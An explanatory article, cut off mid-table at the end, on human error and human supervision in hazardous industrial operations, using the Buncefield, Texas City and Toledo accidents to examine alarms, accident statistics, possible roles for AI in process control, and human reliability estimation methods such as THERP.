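# Human error and human supervision of AI in the control of hazardous physical operations

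## What does supervising a hazardous operation involve, and where does AI come in?

Chemical plants, refineries, fuel depots and nuclear power stations hold materials that can kill people and poison land if they escape. Automatic equipment keeps temperatures, pressures, levels and flows where they should be, and for most of the year it needs little intervention. Operators run the process, usually from a control room. They watch the equipment and have the authority to correct or stop it. This combination is called human supervision, or human oversight in the European Union's AI Act.

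Supervision matters most in an abnormal situation, which the automatic control was not designed to handle but which is not yet an accident. Operators rarely face these situations. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a study of how to predict whether operators will respond correctly to alarms, describes long stretches of monitoring in highly automated plants. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation leaves people the hardest tasks while weakening the skills they need to do them. Developers now propose using AI for parts of this work, from explaining an alarm to moving a valve.

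### The safeguards of a petrol tank

Even filling a large petrol tank, a simple operation by the industry's standards, can end in disaster. On 11 December 2005, Tank 912 at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire, England, overflowed. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped, a vapour cloud exploded, and the fire burned for five days. Over 40 people were injured, but nobody died. The fullest account of the causes is *Buncefield*, by the Competent Authority, the joint regulator of major hazards formed by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the Environment Agency.

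After the explosion, a group of regulators, companies and trade unions wrote HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), which includes worked examples. One example is a tank 20 metres high that holds 10,000 cubic metres and fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. At that rate the level rises four centimetres a minute, so each height on the wall corresponds to a time when the liquid will reach it.

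| Point | Height above the base | Time to overflow at full rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal fill level | 19.52 m | 12 minutes |
| High-level alarm | 19.72 m | 7 minutes |
| Automatic trip | 19.92 m | 2 minutes |
| Overflow | 20.00 m | none |

HSE gives no normal fill level for this tank, so the level in the table is five minutes of filling below the alarm, which is where HSE sets it for a second tank of the same size.

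The first safeguard is level control. A gauge measures the petrol level, and the basic process control system, which includes the operator in normal running, ends the transfer at the normal fill level. If that fails, the petrol reaches the level that sets off the high-level alarm. An alarm doesn't move any valves. In *OperAItor* (2026), a framework in which language-model agents run a simulated chemical process, acknowledging an alarm likewise does not change the state of the process. The operator has to act, and is therefore the next safeguard, with five minutes to stop the flow completely.

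If the operator also fails, the liquid rises to the level that triggers the trip. The trip is part of the safety instrumented system, a separate sensor, logic unit and valve that shut off the flow without human action. HSE wants this system to be physically and electrically separate from the tank gauge. The last safeguard is containment, which consists of a wall around the tank, known as a bund, and drains and catchment areas beyond it. At Buncefield the bunds leaked at their joints. Sound joints would have held the liquid but not the vapour, which spread from the bund into a cloud about 360 metres across. The Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* therefore start from the need to keep petrol inside the tank.

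Engineers count a safeguard as a protection layer only if it can stop the accident independently of whatever started it and of the other safeguards. By that test, Tank 912 had far fewer layers than its equipment list suggested. At 03:05 the gauge stuck while the tank kept filling. Three alarms (user high, high and high-high) all took their reading from that gauge, so none of them sounded. The control-room staff, whom the depot called supervisors, relied on those alarms to know when to stop filling, so one fault disabled the level control, the alarms and the operators' response. The independent high-level switch, which should have closed the pipeline valves, also failed, and by 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents.

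At Buncefield, there were two and a half hours in which a person could have stopped the flow. Human supervision, and any AI added to it, is an effective safeguard if it stops accidents that the other safeguards would let through. An operator who knows the level only from the gauge cannot do this when the gauge sticks, however alert he is. The supervisors at Buncefield had little other information, because for two of the three incoming pipelines they could not see the flow rate or even whether the line was running.

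### Five tasks against the clock

HSE treats an alarm as a chain of four parts: the sensor, the annunciator that sounds or flashes, the operator, and the final element, such as a valve. The operator's part consists of observing, diagnosing, planning and acting. Checking the result is a fifth task. The two minutes HSE allows for the trip include time for one such check and for someone to close another valve from the control room if the trip does not work.

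The first task is to detect that something is wrong. An operator who is present can do this in seconds if the signal is clear. But at Buncefield the whole gauging system had only one screen, and on the night of the accident the display for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows.

Next the operator has to diagnose the problem. A high reading may mean a high level or a faulty sensor, and the petrol may be coming from any of several lines. HSE warns that operators on a well-run site may never have faced the situation before, so they may not know how to respond unless they have practised it.

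The operator then decides whether to close the inlet, divert the petrol to another tank, or ask the sending terminal to stop pumping. An operator who must consult a supervisor first loses minutes. Financial concerns can also affect the decision. Staff at Buncefield understood that two of the pipelines had priority, because slowing them might bring the company a financial penalty.

A supervisor may act with one click, or by radioing a colleague who walks to a manual valve. The tank display at Buncefield had a red "stop" button that several supervisors believed would close the valves, but nobody had ever connected it. Stopping those two pipelines in an emergency depended on the high-level switch, a telephone call to another terminal or a call point on the neighbouring site.

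Finally, the operator has to check that the level has stopped rising, preferably on a different instrument from the one that raised the doubt. HSE likewise says that someone who checks another person's work using the same faulty information can be expected to repeat the error.

The process safety time limits all five tasks. It is the time between a dangerous deviation and the harmful event if nobody and nothing intervenes. For HSE's tank it is 12 minutes, starting when the level passes the normal fill point with petrol still flowing. The alarm sounds after five minutes, which leaves the operator five minutes before the trip and seven before the overflow. All the tasks share that time. An operator who spends four minutes wondering whether the alarm is genuine has one minute left before the trip, which is enough to use a remotely operated valve but probably not to walk across the depot. HSE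 tells assessors to consider both the new operator and the experienced one who has never seen this alarm. It lets them assume, at best, that an ordinary alarm and its operator together fail one time in ten.

Another of HSE's tanks has no automatic trip. The company allows ten minutes at each level, a cautious figure based on timed emergency exercises, which leaves about half an hour between the normal fill level and the overflow. A tank without the automatic safeguard can store less, because people take longer to respond than automatic valves.

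Process safety time also changes as operating conditions change. Shortly before the Buncefield explosion, the flow in the pipeline feeding Tank 912 rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour, and nobody told the supervisors. The increase cut any time they still had to respond by almost two fifths.

### The ways people fail

In its guidance on human failure, HSE distinguishes human errors, which are actions or decisions the person did not intend, from violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule. Errors are divided into slips, lapses and mistakes.

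- A slip is a familiar action that goes wrong in the doing. The operator means to open the inlet of an empty tank and opens the valve of its nearly full neighbour.
- A lapse is a forgotten step. The level reaches the normal fill point, the telephone rings, and the operator never closes the inlet.
- A mistake is a wrong action that the person believes to be right. The supervisors at Buncefield seem to have been unsure which pipeline was filling which tank, and a person with the wrong picture can shut the wrong line with great care.
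- A violation would be filling past the high-level alarm, against the site's procedure, to fit in one more delivery.

The definition of error does not quite fit mistakes, because the person intends the action and only the result is unwelcome. It can also be unclear what counts as a violation. Supervisors at Buncefield sometimes filled tanks past the high alarm, and occasionally past the high-high alarm, but the written procedures did not say whether this was allowed. The categories are useful because the remedies differ. Training does little to prevent slips and lapses, which happen to skilled people who no longer need to concentrate, and better-designed controls are more effective. Mistakes call for training based on good procedures, while violations are often a sign that a rule or a piece of equipment makes the job hard to do properly.

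Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, drew a different distinction in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), based on how people control their actions. Skill-based behaviour runs without conscious attention, as when an experienced operator adjusts a familiar valve. Rule-based behaviour applies a stored rule to a recognised situation, such as closing the inlet when the high alarm sounds. Knowledge-based behaviour occurs when no stored rule fits and the person has to reason from an understanding of how the plant works.

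Moving from rules to reasoning is hard, as Rasmussen shows with testimony from operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear station that suffered a partial meltdown in 1979. One told Congress that he had interpreted a gauge using an emergency procedure written for the accidents its writers expected. "Hardly any of the measurements that we have are direct indications," he said. Another described how the crew kept searching for the right procedure when nobody had written one. A similar problem occurred on a smaller scale at Tank 912. Its gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months, and supervisors sometimes responded by raising it to the top and letting it settle. This rule freed the gauge each time, but the cause of the sticking remained unknown.

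In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), the psychologist James Reason separates active failures from latent failures, which he later called latent conditions. Active failures have an immediate effect and usually come from front-line staff, while latent failures lie dormant until something else sets them off. Opening the wrong valve during a transfer is an active failure. The high-level switch on Tank 912 had a latent one. It needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but the contractors fitted the switch without one, apparently because they thought the padlock was meant to prevent tampering. The switch stayed on the tank for over a year, and the missing padlock left it effectively inoperable after a test.

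Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compares a plant's defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes open, close and move. An accident can happen only when the holes in many slices line up. Control-room operators are one of the slices, but their active failures, like those of other people, can also make holes in the others. A plant that relies on operators for protection therefore also accepts the risk that they will weaken its other defences.

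### Where AI can enter

A person is in the loop if they must approve each of an automatic system's actions before it happens, and on the loop if the system acts while they watch and can intervene. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the first arrangement to a gate and the second to a switch, and draws the line between a system that waits for approval and one that allows a limited time for a veto. Requiring approval is often safer when an action could do harm, but when a tank is filling, the danger is in doing nothing. An AI that must wait for permission to close the inlet will let the tank overflow if the operator has left the room, and HSE warns companies against assuming that an operator will always be present.

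AI could take four places around the tank, and they differ in what the person can still see and stop.

**Predicting or explaining alarms.** Here the AI only supplies information, and the operator still sees every instrument and makes every decision to move a valve. *Advancing Machine Learning in Industry 4.0* (2024) describes alarms that estimate how likely random disturbances are to push a process into an unsafe region. *Hidden Markov Model Based Approach for Diagnosing Cause of Alarm Signals* (2021) aims to give the operator a likely cause along with the alarm. In *Artificial Intelligence in Process Control*, an opinion article in the magazine *The Chemical Engineer*, Brian Neve claims that a model comparing flows with levels could have prevented the Texas City refinery explosion of 2005, in which a distillation tower overfilled and 15 workers died, but he cites no test of this. The same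 comparison would have exposed the stuck gauge on Tank 912 if the model had the pipeline flow data that the supervisors lacked.

Catching this would not have needed AI. The Competent Authority reported that later versions of the depot's gauging system could raise an alarm when level and filling data disagreed. According to an account published by the JRC, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the installed system already had an alarm for unexpected movement, but the page that controlled it was not correctly set up for Tank 912. An AI that explains alarms has to be better than this simple check, and it can also fail if it is not set up correctly.

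**Recommending an action.** The AI proposes closing the inlet or diverting the flow, and the operator accepts or refuses, which puts the operator in the loop. The operator can see everything, and nothing happens without their consent. However, an operator with five minutes may approve the proposal instead of diagnosing the fault. Neve mentions a case at an unnamed plant in which an AI advised replacing a temperature sensor when the cause was a sticking fuel valve. The plant restarted with the fault still there, and a furnace fire followed.

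**Changing set values within limits.** The AI adjusts the filling rate or the level at which filling stops, within a range fixed by engineers. The operator is "on the loop", able to see the values change and take back control. It is harder for the operator to see why a value changed or how the change affects the other safeguards. HSE's alarm heights are based on a maximum filling rate of 1,200 cubic metres an hour. If the permitted range let an AI raise the rate to 1,500, the operator would have four minutes to respond instead of five, and no alarm would signal the loss. The limits therefore have to protect the time people need to respond as well as the tank.

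**Acting inside a safety function.** The AI decides whether the trip operates. HSE asks for the trip to alert the operator and for a separate manual stop, so that a person can see that the trip has worked and try to stop the flow if it has not. At the trip point the tank is two minutes from overflowing, so the operator has little time for judgement, and with faster hazards there is no time at all. Baum and Laux give the example of automatic emergency braking, which nobody can correct in the moment and which people influence only by setting its thresholds beforehand.

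Neve would keep AI out of safety shutdowns altogether, because a shutdown must be certain and a model's output is a probability. No shutdown is certain, as the switch on Tank 912 proved, but a narrower version of his objection holds. HSE expects regular tests to cover every dangerous way a trip can fail, where that is practicable. Engineers can list those ways for a float, a relay and a valve, but it is much less clear how they would list them for a trained model. The objection is much weaker if the AI can only add a trip and can never block one, because the conventional trip is then unaffected and the AI's errors result in unnecessary shutdowns.

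## How much do operators' errors contribute to industrial accidents?

Published estimates of the share of accidents that involve human error range from about one in ten to more than nine in ten. They differ mainly because researchers study different sets of accidents, count different people's errors and stop tracing the causes at different points.

### What the published shares count

James Chang and Cheng-Chung Lin reported one of the lowest figures in *A study of storage tank accidents* (2006). They reviewed 242 accidents between 1960 and 2003 and attributed 29 of them, or 12%, to errors in operation and 80 to lightning. They attributed another 32 to errors in maintenance, which brings the share due to human error to about a quarter. They assigned each accident a single cause, so a case like Buncefield, which involved a stuck gauge, a failed switch and supervisors waiting for an alarm,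 would have to be classed under either equipment or operation.

A larger sample comes from eMARS, the JRC's database of chemical accidents and near misses reported by national authorities. In *Contributions and Consequences coming from Human and Organizational Factors to the Accidents*, Yang, Demichela and colleagues started with the 1,128 reports on file in October 2021 and kept the 532 that named a human or organisational cause. Operator error appears in 199, which is 37% of the reports they kept and 18% of the 1,128. Of the 215 reports that specify some kind of human error, operator error on its own explains 190, or 88%. All three percentages describe practically the same accidents, but the last makes operators look about five times as culpable as the second.

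Yang and colleagues also give organisational factors a share of 93%, against 40% for human error, but the two figures are not comparable because the 40% is a share of reports and the 93% is a share of entries. One report can list several organisational factors, and the 532 reports produced 1,010 entries, of which 71 were blank or unknown. If each of those 71 was the only entry for its report, 87% of the reports named at least one organisational cause, which is still well above the 40% for human error. The analysis assumes, for simplicity, that human and organisational causes are independent. At Buncefield they clearly weren't, since the supervisors relied on the alarms partly because they could not see the pipeline flows.

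Yalcin, Ciftcioglu and Guzel (2023), in *Human Factors Analysis by Classifying Chemical Accidents into Operations*, examined which human factors are associated with which kinds of work. They coded 251 accident reports from five European databases using a scheme from aviation that covers the person's act, the conditions around it, the supervision and the organisation. They included only reports with at least one human error, so the study does not show what share of all accidents involved one.

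| Operation | Accidents | Most frequent factor | Share of those accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and repair | 66 | Skill-based errors | 82% |
| Loading and unloading | 53 | Skill-based errors | 66% |
| Processing | 91 | Organisational processes | 64% |
| Storage | 17 | Organisational processes | 71% |
| Shutdown and start-up | 24 | Organisational processes | 92% |

"Organisational processes" means the way a company runs its daily work, and the most common fault in that category was a missing procedure. The skill-based errors were mostly poor technique in maintenance and lapses of attention in loading. Accidents had four coded causes on average, so although 64% of processing accidents had an organisational cause, every processing accident could still have involved an operator's error. Some groups are small. The 92% for shutdown and start-up, for example, is 22 of 24 accidents. The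 frequency of skill-based errors did not differ significantly between the five operations, so the table doesn't prove that fitters make them more often than control-room staff.

Papers tend to repeat the highest figures without their definitions. In their introduction, Yalcin and colleagues cite earlier publications for figures of over 80% for chemical process accidents and over 90% for nuclear ones. They do give a country and period for one figure, crediting Jung, Woo and Kang with the finding that human error caused 76% of chemical accidents in South Korea between 2008 and 2018.

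| Source | Sample | Period | What the share counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and Lin | 242 storage-tank accidents | 1960–2003 | Operating error as the one assigned cause | 12% |
| Yang and colleagues | 1,128 eMARS reports | On file in October 2021 | Operator error among the recorded causes | 18% |
| Yang and colleagues | The 532 that name a human or organisational cause | Same | Same | 37% |
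| Yang and colleagues | The 215 that specify a human error | Same | Operator error alone | 88% |
| Jung, Woo and Kang | Chemical accidents in South Korea | 2008–2018 | Human error | 76% |
| Yalcin and colleagues | 251 European reports | Not stated | At least one human error | 100%, by selection |

None of the dated samples runs past 2021, so none can show whether newer control systems, with or without AI, have changed the share.

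### Buncefield: waiting for an alarm

Very little of what the supervisors at Buncefield did would have looked like an error at the time. A pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912 on the evening of 10 December 2005, and during the night the level shown on their screen stopped rising. A flat reading during a delivery meant the gauge had stuck, and someone watching the right window on the screen might have noticed. But the supervisors were relying on an alarm that the stuck gauge could not trigger, and the independent switch was already out of action. The vapour exploded at 06:01, almost three hours after the reading went flat.

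The Competent Authority traced these failures to older problems in how the depot was run. Growing throughput had put more pressure on the staff, who got little engineering support from head office. The rules for filling tanks were deficient and staff did not properly follow them, although independent auditors had examined the system. Keeping the fuel moving had become the priority. In 2010 the English courts convicted five companies, including the depot's operating company and the supplier of the switch.

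### Texas City: a level that seemed to fall

Nine months before Buncefield, on 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a 52-metre distillation tower after maintenance. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the explosion that followed and published its findings in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

During the night the crew pumped liquid into the bottom of the tower until the display read 99%. The start-up procedure called for about half that. Operators usually filled the tower higher than the procedure specified, because too little liquid could damage the furnace that heated the tower, and management had never updated the procedure to match this practice. The level instrument covered only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom, so the display could not show how far the liquid had risen above that span.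 One high-level alarm sounded, but a second, independent alarm that should have followed did not.

The night crew left the day crew a sparse log entry. Shortly before ten, the day's board operator, who worked at the control-room console, restarted the feed. The outlet valve stayed closed after conflicting instructions about where the product should go, so for three hours liquid went in and none came out. Meanwhile the displayed level fell slowly to about 80%, because whoever calibrated the instrument had used an outdated density figure and the reading drifted down as the liquid warmed and became less dense. Inflow and outflow appeared on separate screens, and neither showed the difference between them.

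The board operator was also running two other units and had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. A staffing assessment had recommended a second board operator for start-ups of this unit, but BP did not assign one. An experienced supervisor left during the morning for a family emergency, and nobody with comparable knowledge of the unit took over.

Around 12:40 the pressure rose. The crew thought gas trapped during the start-up was the cause, so they vented some and turned the furnace down. That would have been a sensible response to trapped gas, but trapped gas wasn't the problem. At about one o'clock the board operator opened the outlet. The hot liquid leaving the tower warmed the incoming feed through a heat exchanger, which made the tower's contents boil harder, and liquid overflowed from the top. Relief valves sent it to a vent stack that had no flare, and it shot out. The explosion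 killed 15 people in and around temporary office trailers near the stack and injured 180.

### Toledo: one improvisation after another

CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) covers an accident on 20 September 2022 at another refinery that BP ran, in Ohio. The trouble with naphtha, a light liquid about as flammable as petrol, started the evening before and lasted through two shift changes. Naphtha from the top of the crude-oil tower collects in an overhead drum. From there it normally flows to a hydrotreater, which removes sulphur, and to a gas plant, which uses it to clean fuel gas.

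On the evening of the 19th, a board operator partly closed a valve to send more water elsewhere, and water built up in the overhead drum. The drum's new level instrument, in service for about six weeks, read 69% when water began spilling into the naphtha outlet. The old one had read 100% at that point, and nobody had told the operators of the difference. When the display rose to 69% and stopped, the drum appeared to have room left. The water that spilled over upset the gas plant and raised the pressure in the heat exchangers ahead of the hydrotreater.

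**A broken pipe.** Shortly after seven in the morning, a relief valve on those exchangers began to hammer so hard that insulation fell off. Outside operators, who work among the equipment and talk to the control room by radio, asked at 07:48 to bypass that section. The refinery coordinator in the control room refused at first, then agreed at 07:55. By then a leak had started so close to the bypass valve that nobody could reach the valve. At 08:12 a drain line snapped and about 29 tonnes of naphtha escaped. The outside operators drenched the naphtha with water, which probably kept it from igniting, and the refinery shut the hydrotreater down.

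The crude tower kept running with the gas plant bypassed, and its naphtha could leave only through a line to storage. The tower's pressure rose high enough to open relief valves at least 11 times that day, and a high-pressure alarm stayed on for about eight hours. In mid-afternoon, managers and engineers considered shutting the unit down or circulating its oil without fresh feed, but decided against both. One of them summarised the meeting in an email but never sent it. The night crew had instructions to restore the tower's cooling flows and, as far as CSB could establish, did not know about the other options.

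At 16:56 a board operator began to cut off the light crude oil, about a third of the feed, to make less naphtha. The light crude was gone within 15 minutes, and a pump automatically made up the volume with heavy crude. When the new mixture reached the tower 40 minutes later, temperatures climbed, the cooling flows failed one after another, and vapour surged into the overhead drum. The refinery had no procedure for losing all the cooling and no simulator for operators to practise running this tower.

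The level in the drum rose from 65% to 89% in less than two minutes. Two board operators were on duty. One had worked alone at the console for less than a month, and the other, with six years' experience, had come in to help. They feared that liquid would reach a compressor and trip another unit. The line to storage was already full, so at 17:41 one of them opened the valve to the gas plant, reasoning that a plant out of service could at least hold some naphtha. They did not know that the day shift had closed the outlet at the bottom of the plant's tower. They also did not realise that the open bypass gave naphtha a path to the fuel gas drum, which supplies the refinery's furnaces and boilers. As the tower filled, a board operator temporarily suppressed its two high-level alarms.

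At 18:10 an alarm signalled liquid in the fuel gas drum. Six or seven minutes later a board operator radioed the outside crew, heard that the level was above the sight glass, and told them to "just drain it as fast as you guys can". Draining vessels was routine, and the crew assumed the liquid was the nonflammable water solution that sometimes collected in this drum. This time it was naphtha, which was arriving at 18,700 barrels a day, while the closed drain to the flare system could carry only about 9,800. The refinery had no instructions for a high level in the drum. A level meter calibrated for the heavier water solution stuck at 67% when the drum was full, then fell to zero when someone opened a bleed valve next to it, so the drum seemed to be emptying.

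Naphtha reached the furnaces at 18:20, and seven minutes later the coordinator ordered the refinery shut down. By 18:39 the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, one of them a trainee, had unbolted a cover at the drum and were releasing liquid onto the ground, which the refinery's general draining procedure forbade. A nearby gas detector showed an ignitable mixture, but a configuration error had disabled its alarm in the control room, and nobody there seems to have noticed the reading. The vapor cloud caught fire at 18:46, and both men died. At 19:04 a board operator worked out where the naphtha was coming from and closed the valve.

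### Alarm floods

An alarm flood occurs when alarms arrive faster than one operator can deal with them. The usual threshold is ten alarms in ten minutes. The Toledo console reached it at about seven in the morning and, apart from two ten-minute spells, stayed at or above it until the fire. The console logged 3,712 alarms in 12 hours, or about 50 every ten minutes. On the night shift, the rate varied between 24 and 281 every ten minutes. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, which publishes a widely used guide to alarm systems, rates 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes as hard to cope with after an upset. Above 100, it predicts that operators will stop using the alarms.

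A flood of alarms can hide the one that matters. Between 17:30 and 18:45, the most frequent alarm at Toledo was for high flow from the gas plant to the fuel gas drum, the path the naphtha was taking. At 18:30 it went off 22 times in a minute, but CSB found no sign that anyone in the control room acted on it. There were 765 alarms in those 75 minutes, from this source and 202 others.

Six sources produced almost half of the 765 alarms, and most of those were repeats. Ordinary alarm settings would have reduced the repeats. A deadband keeps an alarm from resetting until the measurement has moved well clear of the limit, so a value hovering at the limit sounds the alarm once instead of repeatedly. A short delay before the alarm sounds has a similar effect.

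The refinery's routine alarm statistics did little to reveal the danger because they were monthly. The main industry standard recommends that a console spend less than about 1% of its time in alarm flood, measured over at least 30 days. One per cent of a month is about seven hours, so an operator could be overwhelmed for more than half a shift and the site would still meet the target. Since the accident, the refinery's new owner has begun to analyse floods daily as well as monthly and to follow up each console that exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes. The CSB has closed its recommendation on this issue.

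### Where the chain of causes is cut

CSB states that the cause of the Toledo accident was operators opening valves and removing a flange, which released naphtha to the ground. The same document lists as contributing factors missing safeguards against overflow, the failure to shut down, weak policies for abnormal situations, the alarm flood and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. A statistician adding the accident to a database could therefore count it under operator error based on the stated cause, under organisations based on the contributing factors, or under both if the form allows more than one entry.

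How much blame falls on operators also depends on who classifies the causes. BP's interim report on Texas City, published two months after the explosion, listed hourly workers' failure to follow procedures and poor leadership by the unit's managers among the root causes. The company disciplined people at both levels. The CSB, which had no stake in the refinery, also identified cost-cutting and production pressure from BP's senior executives as causes. BP and the CSB agreed that the outlet valve should have been open.

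Every investigation has to stop somewhere, and Rasmussen observed in 1990 that investigators tend to stop when they reach a familiar cause that they know how to fix. That cause is not always an operator's error. In November 2019, naphtha had already overflowed into Toledo's fuel gas drum once, after the refinery lost steam. Internal investigators asked "why?" repeatedly until they reached solid deposits that had blocked a column in the cold. Both of the resulting long-term actions dealt with that column, and neither addressed the operators' decisions or the open bypass.

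Hindsight also makes errors look more obvious. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an obscure nineteenth-century war. Those who knew how it had ended judged that ending more likely than those who did not, even when he told them to ignore what they knew. Similarly, an investigator with a timeline can pick the one informative alarm out of 765 and wonder how anyone missed it. The managers who met that afternoon also look reckless now for keeping the crude tower running, but by half past four the tower was beginning to settle down.

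### The accidents that operators prevented

The 2019 overflow closely resembled the events that led to the 2022 fire. A board operator faced a high level in the same overhead drum and opened the same valve to the gas plant, which sent naphtha through the same bypass into the fuel gas drum. In 2019, the operators closed the valve before the liquid reached the furnaces. Nothing escaped and nobody was hurt, so the overflow would not appear in a table of accidents.

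Leaving out the accidents that operators prevent distorts the shares more than any choice of coding. Suppose that a plant has 100 upsets that its automatic control cannot handle, and that operators stop 95 of them. Investigators examine the other five, find that an operator could have stopped each, and correctly report that human error was involved in every accident. If the company removed the operators because of that figure, it would have 100 accidents instead of five, unless whatever replaced them also stopped 95 upsets. The real numbers are largely unknown because upsets that cause no accident are seldom reported.

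Operators also cause some of the upsets that they or their colleagues must then stop. At Toledo, operators at the control console caused both the partly closed water valve and the abrupt change of feed. A fair assessment would count the upsets operators cause as well as the accidents they prevent, but neither can be worked out from accident counts alone.

### Cause or symptom?

Many safety researchers think an investigation should not end at "human error." Sidney Dekker's *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* treats error as a symptom of deeper trouble in the system. The engineer Nancy Leveson, whom CSB quotes, says companies apply a double standard when they blame operators after an accident, having assumed in their risk assessments that the same operators would respond correctly. Toledo's assessments did rely on operators answering alarms to keep the gas plant's tower from overflowing.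 The same question of how far to count on people arises in the risk assessments that HSE had reviewed after Buncefield.

There is also a strong case for treating operators' errors as causes. In the ordinary sense of the word, the board operator's decision to open the valve caused the overflow, and closing it in time would have prevented the fire. If investigators treat every error as a symptom, their search for causes has no natural end, because the managers and designers whose decisions led to the operator's error also made mistakes under pressure. Reason, whose work did much to turn attention towards latent conditions, conceded in 1997 that investigators might have gone too far in pursuing causes remote from the accident in time and place.

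One way to test an individual case is to ask whether another competent person in the same position would have done the same. Toledo comes close to a natural experiment, because two crews nearly three years apart faced a full drum and opened the same valve. This suggests that the choice resulted from conditions at the plant, where operators had a rising level, a compressor to protect and no instructions. Only the first crew closed the valve in time. It is hard to say how much of that difference was due to the people, because the second crew, in 2022, had less time as a result of the closed outlet, and alarms were arriving every few seconds.

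The other two accidents fit the same pattern. Supervisors at Buncefield habitually filled tanks until an alarm sounded, and operators at Texas City habitually overfilled the tower at start-up. A habit shared by a whole workforce is poor evidence that any individual was careless. Errors do cause accidents, but treating them as symptoms of other problems is usually a more productive way to prevent the next accident. Replacing the two board operators at Toledo would have left the valve, the bypass and the alarms unchanged.

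Some of Toledo's procedures gave qualified operators full authority to shut a unit down when it was unsafe, but on the evening of the fire nobody used it until naphtha was in the furnaces. One board operator told investigators that he had seen the situation as a "normal upset" and thought the crew could bring it under control. Such authority is of little use when operators don't recognize that they need to stop the process, and the CSB regards it as a last resort that cannot replace automatic protection.

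### Replacing operators or helping them

Figures such as 37% or 88% don't measure the share of accidents that would disappear if a machine did the operator's job, because the machine would need the same instruments. In all three accidents, a wrong level reading made the level look safer than it was. The reading stayed constant at Buncefield, fell at Texas City, and at Toledo stopped short of the high-high alarm and then dropped to zero. An automatic controller that relied on those readings would have kept filling. Toledo's automatic pump worked as designed when it replaced the light crude with heavy, and that change helped to upset the tower.

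There is nonetheless a good case for automating some decisions, and this can be done without AI. An interlock that closed the naphtha valve when the gas plant's tower was too full would have stopped the overflow, however busy the control room was. The gas plant's design had included this automatic closure, but the review team appears to have deleted it in 2016 because it considered a relief valve enough protection. After the fire, the new owner limited how far the naphtha valve can open and installed an automatic drain on the fuel gas drum.

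AI could more plausibly help with diagnosis, since in each case the operators did not know where the liquid was, though here too simpler tools come first. After Texas City, CSB recommended a display that compares what flows into a tower with what flows out, and it suggested the same kind again after Toledo, 17 years later. Toledo's new owner has added an alarm that goes off when the fuel gas drum's two level meters disagree, which is a strong sign that the liquid is naphtha and not water. An AI assistant would have to find the source of an overflow faster than these tools do, without further distracting operators during a flood of alarms.

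Much of the work in which people make errors is also done outside the control room. Nearly half of the accidents that Yalcin and colleagues studied happened during maintenance or loading, where skill-based errors were the most frequent factor. In processing, the largest group, the most frequent factor was organisational processes. If a procedure has not been written, an AI at the console cannot follow it. The Morrissey brothers were outside at the drum with a radio, and they were wrong about what the drum contained. To help them, an assistant would have had to recognise the naphtha and tell them about it.

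## How is the probability of a human error estimated?

A human error probability (HEP) is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error. If operators open the wrong valve in 3 of every 1,000 transfers, the HEP is 0.003. Unlike an accident count, the HEP takes into account the occasions when operators succeed. A company could count errors and opportunities for a routine transfer, but not for an alarm that sounds once in ten years, so someone has to estimate the HEP.

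Human reliability analysis (HRA) methods estimate the probability of a human error. Most come from the nuclear industry. In *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, written for HSE, Bell and Holroyd (2009) found 72 tools and judged 17 potentially useful to HSE.

### From a task to a number

An analysis starts by defining a task whose failure would matter. For HSE's example tank, the task could be to stop the flow within five minutes of the high-level alarm, before the petrol reaches the trip. The definition has to be exact because it determines what counts as failure. Under this one, an operator who closes the inlet after six minutes has failed, even though the petrol stays in the tank.

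The analyst then breaks the task into steps, preferably with the help of people who do the job. For the tank, the steps are detection, diagnosis, decision, action and checking. The operator could make an error at any step, for instance by reading the neighbouring tank's level or closing the wrong valve. The analyst lists these possible errors before estimating the probability of each.

Some errors do no harm because somebody corrects them in time, which analysts call recovery. An operator who has closed the wrong valve may see that the tank level is still rising and try again. The analyst reduces the HEP to allow for this, but also has to consider dependence. If the operator is wrong about which pipeline is feeding the tank, the same belief may cause the second attempt to fail too.

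The result goes into a model of the whole plant. An event tree starts with an initiating event and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. A fault tree works backward from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In both, the operator's failure has a probability, just as a pump's or a valve's does.

### THERP: a value for every step

THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, treats a task rather like a machine assembled from parts. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set it out in draft for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and a final edition followed in 1983. The analyst looks up each step in a table, adjusts the value for the conditions and combines the steps. Some of the final edition's values are:

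| Error | Probability |
|---|---|
| Omitting a step from a short written procedure with check boxes | 0.001 |
| The same without check boxes | 0.003 |
| Choosing the wrong control from a group that differ only in their labels | 0.003 |
| Missing an error when checking routine work against written instructions | 0.1 |
| Failing to respond to a single alarm | 0.0001 |
| Failing to respond to a given alarm when ten sound close together | 0.05 |
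| The same when more than 40 sound | 0.25 |

Each value has an uncertainty range. For example, the 0.003 for choosing the wrong control could be too high or too low by a factor of three. Stress raises the values. For a skilled operator under fairly high stress, THERP doubles them for step-by-step work and multiplies them by five for work that needs continual decisions.

Suppose an operator follows a short procedure without check boxes and has to choose one valve from a labelled group. Omitting the critical step and choosing the wrong valve each have a probability of 0.003, so the probability of making at least one of these errors is about 0.006. If the operator would notice and correct nine in ten of these errors, the probability of an uncorrected error is about 0.0006.

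Diagnosis doesn't divide so neatly into steps, so THERP makes it depend on time. Its basic curve gives the chance that a control-room team has still not diagnosed a single abnormal event some minutes after a clear signal:

| Minutes since the signal | Probability of no correct diagnosis |
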